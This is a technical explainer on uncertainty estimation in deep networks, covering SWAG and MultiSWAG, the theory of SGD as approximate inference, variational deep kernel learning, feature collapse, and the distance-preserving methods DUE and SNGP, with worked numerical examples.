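SWAG records the network's weights near the end of training, while they are still moving in large steps, and fits a Gaussian to them. The average of the recorded weights becomes the centre of the Gaussian, and their spread becomes its covariance. SWAG doesn't use the curvature of the loss, so it needs no second derivatives, and it adds little computation to training.

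### Averaging the weights that training visits

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of examples, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats with the next batch. The learning rate scales each step. Every batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights follow a noisy path, and practitioners normally lower the learning rate late in training to let them settle.

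Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps the learning rate high instead. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They start from a network that has had all, or about three quarters, of its usual training. SGD then continues at a constant learning rate, and SWA takes a snapshot $w_i$ of the weights after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. The final network uses the average of the $T$ snapshots:

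$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i .$$

A network with averaged weights can be far more accurate than any of the snapshots. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100 at a fixed learning rate for 300 epochs. The individual snapshots stayed at about 65% accuracy, but the network with the average of the weights from epoch 140 onwards reached 81.7%.

They explain this using the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. A draw from a standard Gaussian in a million dimensions almost always lies about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$ standard deviations from the centre, while the average of 100 independent draws lies only about 100 from it. Similarly, SGD with a constant learning rate circles the edge of a region of good weights, and averaging the weights it visits gives a point closer to the middle. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces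 weight averaging to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990, and suggests that it may substitute for lowering the learning rate.

The averaged network is generally not the MAP network. Izmailov and colleagues found that its training loss was often slightly higher than with ordinary SGD, although its test error was lower. SWAG and KFAC-Laplace therefore have different centres as well as different covariances, and either could explain a difference in their scores. Comparing SWAG with SWA isolates the effect of the covariance. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of sleep scoring, builds both from the same training path to allow this comparison.

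### From snapshots to a Gaussian

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) added the covariance in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Their algorithm starts with the pretrained weights and updates three records at each new snapshot:

1. the running mean of the weights, $\bar{w}$;
2. the running mean of the squared weights, $\overline{w^2}$, with each weight squared separately;
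3. a matrix $D$, which gains the column $w_i - \bar{w}_i$, the snapshot's deviation from the running mean at that point. Once $D$ has $K$ columns, each new column replaces the oldest.

When training ends, the two running means give the variance of every weight, and the stored deviations give a second estimate that includes covariances:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\bigl(\overline{w^2} - \bar{w}^2\bigr), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\, D D^\top .$$

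The diagonal matrix covers every weight but ignores how the weights moved together. The low-rank matrix describes their joint movement, though only in the directions spanned by the $K$ columns, which number at most $K$. It includes covariances between layers, which KFAC-Laplace leaves out. SWAG averages the two matrices:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\Bigl(\bar{w},\; \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

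Both matrices contain each weight's variance, so adding them without the factor of one half would count it twice. Maddox and colleagues also tried other factors on a Wide ResNet, and one half worked best over several runs.

To draw a network, SWAG needs two vectors of independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with $K$ entries:

$$w = \bar{w} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, D z_2 .$$

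The first noise term moves each weight independently, and the second moves all the weights together along a random combination of the stored deviations. Sampling this way avoids building the full covariance matrix.

SWAG stores the $K$ deviations and the two running means, a total of $K + 2$ vectors the size of the network. Maddox and colleagues used $K = 20$ for image classification, so a network with a million weights needs 22 million numbers, or 88 megabytes at four bytes each. These vectors can stay off the graphics processor. For the ImageNet layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, SWAG stores about 43 million numbers apart from the mean, about eight times as many as the two Kronecker factors. For the layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs, it stores about 108,000, less than half as many as the factors. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) limits the storage by applying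 SWAG to a small set of trainable parameters.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights and SWAG takes the snapshots $(1, 0)$, $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. Their mean is $(2, 1)$. The mean of the squares is $(1 + 9 + 4)/3 = 4.667$ for the first weight, so its variance is $4.667 - 2^2 = 0.667$. The variance of the second weight is also $(0 + 4 + 1)/3 - 1^2 = 0.667$.

For simplicity, take the deviations from the final mean. They are $(-1, -1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so $DD^\top$ has 2 in every position. Dividing by $K - 1 = 2$ gives 1 in every position. The combined covariance is

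$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\begin{bmatrix} 0.667 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.667 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right) = \begin{bmatrix} 0.833 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.833 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The weights always rose or fell together, so the path runs along the direction $(1, 1)$. The variance in that direction is $0.833 + 0.5 = 1.333$. The variance in the perpendicular direction, $(1, -1)$, is $0.833 - 0.5 = 0.333$. The snapshots did not vary in this direction, so its variance comes entirely from the diagonal term.

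For one draw, let $z_1 = (0.5, -1)$ and $z_2 = (-0.4, 0.8, 0.3)$. The diagonal noise is $0.577 \times (0.5, -1) = (0.29, -0.58)$. The low-rank noise is $0.5 \times (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.6$ for both weights. Adding both to the mean gives a network with weights of about $(2.89, 1.02)$.

SWAG itself measures each deviation from the running mean. If the run started with the first snapshot, the deviations would be $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the low-rank part would be half as large. This difference is much smaller when SWAG stores only the last 20 deviations of a long run, because the running mean has nearly stopped changing by then.

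### Can training noise sample a posterior?

The spread of the snapshots is not necessarily related to the posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) argued that it is, based on their analysis of SGD with a constant learning rate in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

Their result is easiest to derive for one weight. Let the average loss per example have curvature $a$ and its minimum at zero, and let $c$ be the variance of the gradient across examples. With batches of $S$ examples, the noise in the gradient has variance $c/S$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta a$, which pulls it towards the minimum, and adds noise with variance $\eta^2 c/S$. The spread stops changing when the pull and the noise balance, so its variance $v$ satisfies

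$$v = (1 - \eta a)^2 v + \frac{\eta^2 c}{S}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad v \approx \frac{\eta c}{2aS}$$

for a small learning rate. With $N$ training examples, the curvature of the summed loss is $Na$, so the posterior variance is $1/(Na)$. The two variances are equal when $\eta = 2S/(Nc)$. For 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and $c = 1$, this learning rate is 0.004.

For many weights, Mandt and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same throughout the region SGD visits, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl. Under SGD, the weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. Its overall width depends on the learning rate and batch size, but its shape also depends on how the noise varies between directions. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous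 step, changes the width but not the shape.

Consider a bowl with curvature 4 in one direction and 0.2 in another. The posterior variance should be 20 times as large in the flat direction. The formula for $v$ gives that ratio only if the noise is equally strong in both directions:

| Variance of the gradient noise | SGD's variance in the flat direction, relative to the steep one |
|---|---|
| Equal in both directions | 20 times |
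| Proportional to the curvature | Equal |
| Proportional to the curvature squared | One twentieth |

Maddox and colleagues simulated a bowl with these curvatures and equal noise in every direction, and SGD reproduced the correct Gaussian. But Mandt and colleagues show that when the model is correct and data are plentiful, we should expect noise proportional to the curvature. SGD then spreads equally in every direction, so the curvature can't be inferred from its spread.

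They also found that, under their assumptions, multiplying each gradient by a suitably scaled inverse of the noise covariance makes SGD sample from the exact posterior. The correction matters even for linear regression. On a data set about protein structure, it reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior from 1,000.9 to 1.8, where zero means the two are identical. The full correction needs a matrix with a row and column for every weight, which is impractical for a deep network, and SWAG uses plain SGD.

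### Where the theory fails

Maddox and colleagues tested the assumptions on deep networks and concluded that they do not hold. They computed the learning rate at which SGD should match the posterior and found it at least ten times too large for practical training, for example about 4 instead of the usual 0.1. They suggest that gradient noise is absent in many directions, whereas the theory requires it in all of them.

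In a trained PreResNet-164, a 164-layer image classifier, the curvature of the loss ranged from −272 to 3,580. The loss therefore curved downwards in at least one direction, which also conflicts with the theory's assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped. The assumption of constant gradient noise had more support. The total amount of noise stayed nearly constant while the learning rate was constant, although the noise in individual directions may still have changed.

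The theory therefore cannot justify SWAG's covariance for a deep network. The case for the method has to rest on measurements of the loss.

### Does the Gaussian match the loss surface?

Maddox and colleagues computed the main directions of the SWAG covariance for a PreResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-100. They then moved the weights away from the SWA solution along each direction and recomputed the training loss, including weight decay. The loss rose slowly in directions where SWAG had a large variance and faster where it had a small one. The loss contours also lined up well with the fitted Gaussian in the plane of the first and second directions and in the plane of the third and fourth. They found similar results for other networks and for CIFAR-10. SWAG with only a diagonal covariance had almost no variance in these directions, which supports storing the deviations.

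This is good evidence, but only for directions in which SGD moved. Maddox and colleagues warn that SWAG probably underestimates the variance in random directions. With a million weights and $K = 20$, on average only 20 millionths of a random direction's squared length lies in the space spanned by the stored deviations. Maddox and colleagues partly defend SWAG by citing Gur-Ari and colleagues, who argue that SGD moves mainly in directions of high curvature, where predictions change quickly. If so, the directions that SWAG misses may matter less for predictions, at least on data like the training data.

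Other measurements conflict with the match itself. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) also examined the main directions of SGD's path and found that the weights varied more along those where the loss was sharper, across several batch sizes and learning rates. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) summarises the finding as a power law in which the variance is roughly proportional to $F^{-4}$. The flatness $F$ is the distance between the two points on either side of the minimum where the loss is $e$ times its lowest value. Doubling the flatness would cut the variance by a factor of about 16, whereas in a posterior the variance should rise.

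*Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) offers a reason for low weight variance in flat directions. Training normally uses every example once per epoch, so if one batch pushes the weights too far one way, the remaining batches tend to push them back. In a steep direction, the pull towards the minimum erases early pushes before later ones can cancel them. In a flat direction, the early pushes persist, and later ones nearly cancel them by the end of the epoch. SWAG usually takes its snapshots at the end of an epoch, which could make its variance in flat directions too small.

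The two sets of measurements come from different networks and training settings, and it isn't clear how much of the disagreement this explains. Both leave doubt about the flat directions, which matter under dataset shift. KFAC-Laplace gives a large variance to the weights attached to an input unit that was almost never active in training. In SWAG, those weights receive almost no gradient and barely move, and SWAG adds no prior variance to them, so their variance is close to zero. If an unfamiliar photograph strongly activates the unit, the networks sampled from SWAG's posterior will all respond to it in nearly the same way.

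### What sets the width

The learning rate has the most direct effect on the posterior's width. In the theory of Mandt and colleagues, doubling it doubles the variance, and Maddox and colleagues confirm that SWAG's covariance depends on it in practice. They advise choosing the rate by the likelihood on validation data. As with the prior precision in KFAC-Laplace, a width that suits validation data from the training distribution may not suit shifted data. The prior enters through weight decay, so changing it requires retraining.

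The collection schedule determines which weight movements SWAG treats as uncertainty. If collection is too short, SGD covers only part of the region and the Gaussian is too narrow. If it starts too early, the weights may still be moving in a consistent direction, and SWAG includes this drift in the variance. A weight that moves steadily by 0.01 per epoch for 140 epochs gets a standard deviation of about 0.40 from the diagonal estimate, even if it never fluctuates. A related problem can arise on very small data sets, where *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) reports that a wandering path inflates the variance.

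$K$ mainly affects the shape of the posterior. The low-rank matrix is divided by $K - 1$, so storing more deviations doesn't necessarily make it larger. Storing more adds directions in which weights can vary together and extends the low-rank estimate further back along the training path. Outside the stored directions, only the diagonal term contributes. For a PreResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found that 30 samples with $K = 20$ were enough to match the accuracy of SWA. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) instead uses the singular values of the covariance matrix to choose the smallest $K$ that seems reasonable.

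Settings vary widely between studies:

| Study | Learning rate | Snapshots | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddox and colleagues, CIFAR | 0.01 or 0.05 | One per epoch for about 140 epochs | 20 |
| Maddox and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.001 | Four per epoch for 10 epochs | 20 |
| *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* | Chosen for each network | 200 | 100 |
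| *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 100 |

Two results for "SWAG" may therefore come from Gaussians of quite different widths, as with KFAC-Laplace.

### Correcting batch normalisation

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each unit's activations and divides by a standard deviation. During training, these statistics come from the current batch. For prediction, the network uses values it accumulated during training.

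Those stored values apply to the weights that produced them. Suppose a unit's activations had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 during training. A sampled network has different weights, so the same unit might have a mean of 6. With the old statistics, its normalised activations would average $(6 - 5)/2 = 0.5$ instead of 0. These errors accumulate through the layers, so the sampled network may predict badly even if its weights are good.

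The remedy is to pass training data through each sampled network and measure the statistics again. SWA does this once, for the averaged weights, while SWAG does it for every sample, which adds computation at prediction time. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used a random 10% of the training data for each pass. They also found that SWAG's NLL on a Wide ResNet was significantly worse without the correction.

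### MultiSWAG

SWAG is a single-basin method because all its snapshots come from one training run and normally stay around one solution, even if the Gaussian fitted to them is wide. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that this limits SWAG's ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) proposed MultiSWAG in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. It trains $M$ networks from different random starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian to each, and combines them with equal weight:

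$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}(w;\, \bar{w}_m, \Sigma_m).$$

Wilson and Izmailov draw 20 networks from each Gaussian and average all the predictions, so five training runs give 100 networks. They argue that an independent run adds more to the average than another sample from the same Gaussian, because networks from the same basin often make similar predictions.

MultiSWAG averages weights only within a run. Two runs can learn the same features but assign them to different units, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated features. Averaging their predictions avoids this problem.

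Training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble with the same number of runs, but prediction requires many more networks. For cases where that is too slow, Wilson and Izmailov define MultiSWA, which keeps only the averaged network $\bar{w}_m$ from each run and discards the SWAG covariances. Its predictions require the same amount of compute as a deep ensemble's.

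## How does variational deep kernel learning represent uncertainty?

KFAC-Laplace and SWAG put a probability distribution over a network's weights. Variational deep kernel learning keeps a single setting of the weights and puts the distribution over the function that turns the network's features into class scores. This function is a Gaussian process, which becomes more uncertain as the features move away from those of the training data. An unfamiliar image can therefore raise the uncertainty only if the network gives it unfamiliar features. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version, SV-DKL.

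### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite set of inputs, the function's values follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(x, x')$ supplies the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between the two inputs:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Bigr).$$

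The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how much the function varies around its mean, assumed here to be zero. The length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation decreases with distance.

Training data narrow the distribution. Let $y$ hold the $N$ training targets, observed with noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and each training input. The function's value at $x_*$ then has the posterior mean and variance

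$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v_* = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

The variance starts at its prior value, $k(x_*, x_*)$, and the training data reduce it. With one noise-free training point and a signal variance of 1, the posterior variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$:

| Distance in length-scales | Correlation with the training value | Posterior variance |
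|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 |

Close to the training point, the function's value is almost certain. Three length-scales away, the training point gives almost no information about the function, so the variance is close to its prior value.

Images cause two problems for this approach. First, the exact calculation needs a matrix with a row and column for every training example, which means 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of examples. Second, distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to similarity, since moving a photograph of a dog a few pixels to the left changes most of the pixel values. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) point out in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that common kernels can only adjust how smooth the function is and cannot learn a better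 representation of the data.

### A network inside the kernel

A deep kernel applies an ordinary kernel to the features $\phi(x)$ that a neural network computes:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k\bigl(\phi(x), \phi(x')\bigr).$$

If the network gives both positions of the dog similar features, the kernel treats the two photographs as close.

The network's weights are parameters of the kernel, like the length-scale, and training finds one value for each rather than a posterior distribution. The method is therefore not a Bayesian neural network in the sense that KFAC-Laplace and SWAG are. The *Theory Guide* for Lightning UQ Box, a software library for uncertainty methods, lists deep kernel learning among methods that model a distribution over functions, and Laplace and SWAG among those that treat the parameters as random.

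Last-layer Laplace is a closely related method. Ober and colleagues note that Bayesian inference over the last layer is equivalent to deep kernel learning with a linear kernel. With an RBF kernel, the variance instead depends on distance from the training features and never exceeds the prior variance. With either kernel, two inputs with identical features get identical predictions.

### From features to class probabilities

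An earlier model by the same group handled only regression with a single output. SV-DKL extends it to classification. The network first maps an image to $Q$ features. The model then divides the features into small groups and applies a separate Gaussian process to each of the $J$ groups. Finally, a matrix $A$ with one row per class mixes their values $f_1, \dots, f_J$ into logits:

$$z_c = \sum_{j=1}^{J} A_{cj} f_j(x), \qquad p(y = c \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(z)_c .$$

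Each logit is a weighted sum of functions that each take a few features as input, which is why the processes are called additive. The mixing matrix $A$ lets classes share these processes. After training on handwritten digits, the logit for 9 combined its own process with those for 0 and 6. In their experiments, Wilson and colleagues gave the network one output feature per class, applied one Gaussian process to each feature and started $A$ as the identity matrix.

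The groups are small to limit computation. SV-DKL places a grid of points across the inputs of each process. With 64 points per feature, the grid needs 4,096 points for two features and about a billion for five.

Small groups can also lead SV-DKL to give a low variance to an unfamiliar combination of familiar features. The variance of a logit is $\sum_j A_{cj}^2 v_j$, where $v_j$ depends only on the features in group $j$. Suppose the training images have features near $(0, 5)$ and $(5, 0)$, with one process per feature. A new image at $(5, 5)$ is far from all of them, but the variance is low because each process was trained on values near 5. A single process over both features would have a high variance there.

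### Inducing points

Inducing points make large data sets manageable by removing the need for the large matrix over training examples. They are $m$ locations $Z$ in feature space, and the function's values at those locations, $u$, summarise the whole function. The prior on $u$ is Gaussian, $p(u) = \mathcal{N}(0, K_{ZZ})$, where $K_{ZZ}$ holds the kernel values between inducing points.

In the standard construction, knowing $u$ still leaves some uncertainty about the function between the inducing points. SV-DKL instead computes the function values by interpolation, as $f = Mu$, so all uncertainty about $f$ comes from uncertainty about $u$. Each row of $M$ has only a few non-zero entries. With linear interpolation, a feature value of 0.3 between grid points at 0 and 1 would give $f = 0.7u_0 + 0.3u_1$.

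The softmax rules out an exact formula for the posterior over $u$. SV-DKL approximates it with a Gaussian for each process:

$$q(u) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \mathcal{N}(u_j;\, m_j, S_j).$$

Training adjusts the means $m_j$ and covariances $S_j$ of this variational distribution $q$ until it is as close as possible to the true posterior. Sampling with a full covariance matrix for $m$ grid points would be slow, so when a process takes several features, SV-DKL builds a square root of $S_j$ as a Kronecker product with one small factor per feature. KFAC also uses a Kronecker product to represent a layer's curvature.

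### The training objective

Laplace and SWAG fit their Gaussians to weights from ordinary training. SV-DKL instead trains everything together, including the network's weights, the kernel's length-scales, the mixing matrix and $q$. The objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can never exceed the log marginal likelihood:

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q(u)}\bigl[\log p(y_i \mid f_i)\bigr] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(u)\,\Vert\,p(u)\bigr].$$

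The sum rewards functions that give high probability to the training labels. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. For a single inducing value with prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, a variational distribution with mean 2 and variance 0.1 has a penalty of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(0.1 + 2^2 - 1 - \ln 0.1\bigr) \approx 2.7 .$$

The move is worthwhile only if it raises the total log probability of the training labels by more than 2.7. If no training features lie near an inducing point, the value at that point barely affects the first term, and the penalty pulls the value's distribution back towards the prior. This keeps the process uncertain in parts of feature space without training data.

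The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so improving $q$ narrows it. Changing the network's weights can also raise the marginal likelihood itself, so training uses the marginal likelihood to choose them. Laplace users maximise the marginal likelihood too, but usually to set one prior precision or one per layer, whereas variational deep kernel learning uses it to set every weight in the network.

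The first term is a sum over examples, so a random batch can estimate it. With a batch of $B$ examples and $T$ draws from $q$, the estimate is

$$\frac{N}{TB} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p\bigl(y_i \mid f_i^{(t)}\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(u)\,\Vert\,p(u)\bigr].$$

For 50,000 images and batches of 5,000, the factor $N/B$ is 10. Wilson and colleagues found that one draw per batch was enough. They first trained the network with an ordinary softmax, then fitted the Gaussian processes to its features, and finally trained everything jointly. The trained model makes predictions with the same kind of sampling. It runs the network once and then draws many times from the Gaussian processes, which takes little compute.

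### What the original tests measured

Wilson and colleagues compared SV-DKL with the same network without Gaussian processes. They tested both on predicting delays for 5.9 million flights and on other data, including the tabular data sets Connect4 and Covtype and small photographs.

| Data set | Network accuracy | SV-DKL accuracy | Network NLL | SV-DKL NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline delays | 77.3% | 78.1% | 0.474 | 0.461 |
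| Connect4 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 0.495 | 0.449 |
| Covtype | 82.4% | 86.0% | 0.435 | 0.365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | 77.0% | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.1% | 92.3% | 0.309 | 0.308 |

SV-DKL was more accurate throughout, but on images its NLL was almost the same as the network's. Training on the airline data took about four hours instead of half an hour.

Most of the gain came from joint training. On Covtype, adding Gaussian processes to fixed pretrained features raised accuracy only from 82.4% to 82.7%, while training the network and the Gaussian processes together raised it to 86.0%. Joint training also gave the network extra training steps, which may explain part of the difference. The experiments did not measure calibration or include dataset shift, so they support SV-DKL as a classifier but leave its uncertainty largely untested.

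### Feature collapse

A Gaussian process measures distance between features, but a network may map very different images to nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse. Suppose a two-class model uses one Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1, where positive values favour "cat", and is trained on a single photograph of a cat. The function's value at that photograph is known to be 2, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.88.

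Now the model receives a picture of a bird. If the bird's features lie 3 length-scales from the cat's, the posterior mean is 0.02 and the variance is 0.9999, so the averaged probability of "cat" is about 0.50. If the network places the bird's features only 0.1 length-scales away, the mean is 1.99, the variance is 0.01, and the probability is again 0.88. The variance formula works correctly in both cases, but in the second the network has removed the information that distinguishes the bird from the cat.

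*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an unconstrained network can discard information that does not help it predict the training labels. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs may learn to measure ears and snouts and ignore feathers.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the effect visible in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane and then passed a grid of other points through it. The unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point far from both clusters landed on top of the training data. On real images, they found that SV-DKL with an unconstrained network separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers no better than chance.

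### How the marginal likelihood can overfit

Statisticians often trust the marginal likelihood to prevent overfitting, because it balances fit against complexity. Ober and colleagues show that this protection can fail when the kernel contains a neural network. For regression, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl|K + \sigma_n^2 I\bigr| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y .$$

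The first term penalises complexity, because its determinant is large when the training points are uncorrelated under the kernel and small when they are strongly correlated. The second term measures fit.

Ober and colleagues prove that the fit term always equals $-N/2$ at the optimum if the signal variance is trainable. We can write $K + \sigma_n^2 I = \sigma_f^2 C$, where $C$ does not depend on $\sigma_f^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives $\sigma_f^2 = y^\top C^{-1} y / N$, which makes the fit term $-N/2$. Two fully trained kernels can therefore differ only in the complexity term, which improves mainly when the training points become more correlated.

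Two training points are enough to show the incentive. Let both targets be 1, let the noise variance be 1% of the signal variance, and let $\rho$ be the correlation that the kernel assigns to the pair. With the best signal variance, the log marginal likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1.01 + \rho}{1.01 - \rho} + \text{constant}.$$

Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.99 adds 2.3. If the targets are 1 and −1, the same change subtracts 2.3. So the objective rewards correlation between points with similar targets, even if their inputs differ. An ordinary RBF kernel has only a few parameters and can't exploit this much, but a deep network can move individual points until they correlate.

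van Amersfoort and colleagues connect this incentive to feature collapse. They argue that if a network can move training points arbitrarily close together and the noise variance can approach zero, the marginal likelihood has no upper limit. Only the network's limited capacity stops it in practice. However, their argument concerns training points. It doesn't prove that a bird must land among the cats, although a network that compresses its training data is likely to lose details that would have kept the bird apart.

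### Overfitting in practice

Ober and colleagues trained a deep kernel on 200 points from a smooth one-dimensional curve. Its fit was jagged and badly wrong outside the data, while an ordinary Gaussian process fitted the same points smoothly. An ordinary neural network of the same depth also overfitted less. The deep kernel had assigned a correlation close to 1 between all the points.

On five tabular regression tasks, deep kernels trained on the full data at every step overfitted drastically, in most cases more than ordinary networks. Training on small random batches reduced the overfitting and gave the deep kernel the best test log-likelihood of the deep models on every task but one, even though its training objective, the marginal likelihood, was usually lower. On the Boston housing data, the objective reached 0.47 per example with small batches and 2.47 without. A higher marginal likelihood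 therefore did not indicate a better model, and Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels work in practice because of the noise from small batches.

They tested this explanation on images by making the batches larger. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 images raised the jointly trained model's NLL from 1.13 to 1.45. When the network was fixed after pretraining, the NLL fell slightly, from 1.14 to 1.07. Joint training showed a similar pattern when estimating people's ages from photographs: doubling the batch size improved the objective but raised the NLL from 4.7 to 10.4. The age results varied widely between the three runs, so the CIFAR-10 comparison is stronger evidence. Their model also omits SV-DKL's grid and mixing matrix, but the finding is still a concern for the original recipe, which used batches of 5,000 images.

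Deep kernels still had some advantage over ordinary networks. With batches of 100 and no data augmentation, the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.15 for the jointly trained deep kernel model and 0.18 for the ordinary network. When Ober and colleagues added random crops and flips, as most practitioners do, both had an ECE of about 0.09, and the gap in NLL shrank, with 0.64 for the deep kernel model and 0.70 for the network.

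Their most direct remedy for overfitting was to treat the network's weights as uncertain too. On the one-dimensional curve, sampling the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo removed the overfitting completely. For images, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to the gradient steps so that training visits many plausible networks. The ECE on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.15 to 0.13, but each prediction then required 50 networks. This loses the main practical advantage of deep kernels, which is that they need only a single pass through one network.

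### Preserving distance with DUE and SNGP

Two later methods keep the weights fixed and limit what the network can do to distances. DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), from van Amersfoort and colleagues, and SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), from Liu and colleagues, both aim for features that satisfy a bi-Lipschitz condition:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert, \qquad L_1 > 0 .$$

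The lower bound stops the network from merging different inputs, and the upper bound stops small changes to an input from causing large changes in its features.

Residual networks can come close to meeting this condition with little extra computation. A residual block adds a correction to its input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha < 1$, the corrections for two inputs a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $\alpha r$, so the outputs are between $(1 - \alpha)r$ and $(1 + \alpha)r$ apart. Each further block with the same $\alpha$ multiplies the lower bound by $1 - \alpha$ and the upper bound by $1 + \alpha$.

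Spectral normalisation controls $\alpha$. A weight matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit $c$, scales the matrix to bring the norm down to $c$. This is faster and needs considerably less memory than using reversible networks, which can guarantee the bi-Lipschitz condition.

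DUE and SNGP put different Gaussian processes on these features. DUE keeps inducing points and the ELBO but gives each class a process over all the features together, so it can detect unfamiliar combinations of features that SV-DKL misses. It also needs no pretraining. On CIFAR-10 it worked with only 10 inducing points, and an epoch took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary network. Using 1,000 inducing points did not significantly change accuracy or NLL.

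SNGP replaces the process with an ordinary layer that approximates it. It passes the features $h$ through $D = 1{,}024$ cosine functions with random, fixed weights $W$ and offsets $b$, and gives class $k$ a trainable weight vector $\beta_k$:

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh + b), \qquad z_k = \Phi(h)^\top \beta_k .$$

The product $\Phi(h)^\top \Phi(h')$ approximates the RBF kernel. SNGP fits a Laplace posterior over $\beta_k$, with precision $I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})\,\Phi_i \Phi_i^\top$, where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $i$. SNGP is thus a form of last-layer Laplace on cosine features, with a separate covariance for each class.

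SNGP's approximation has a fixed number of weights per class, and enough data can determine them all, so its variance can shrink even where there are no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained the output layers of SNGP and DUE on points from a curve, leaving a gap in the middle. With 1,000 training points, both were uncertain in the gap. With a million, SNGP's uncertainty there had almost vanished, while DUE's was about the same as before.

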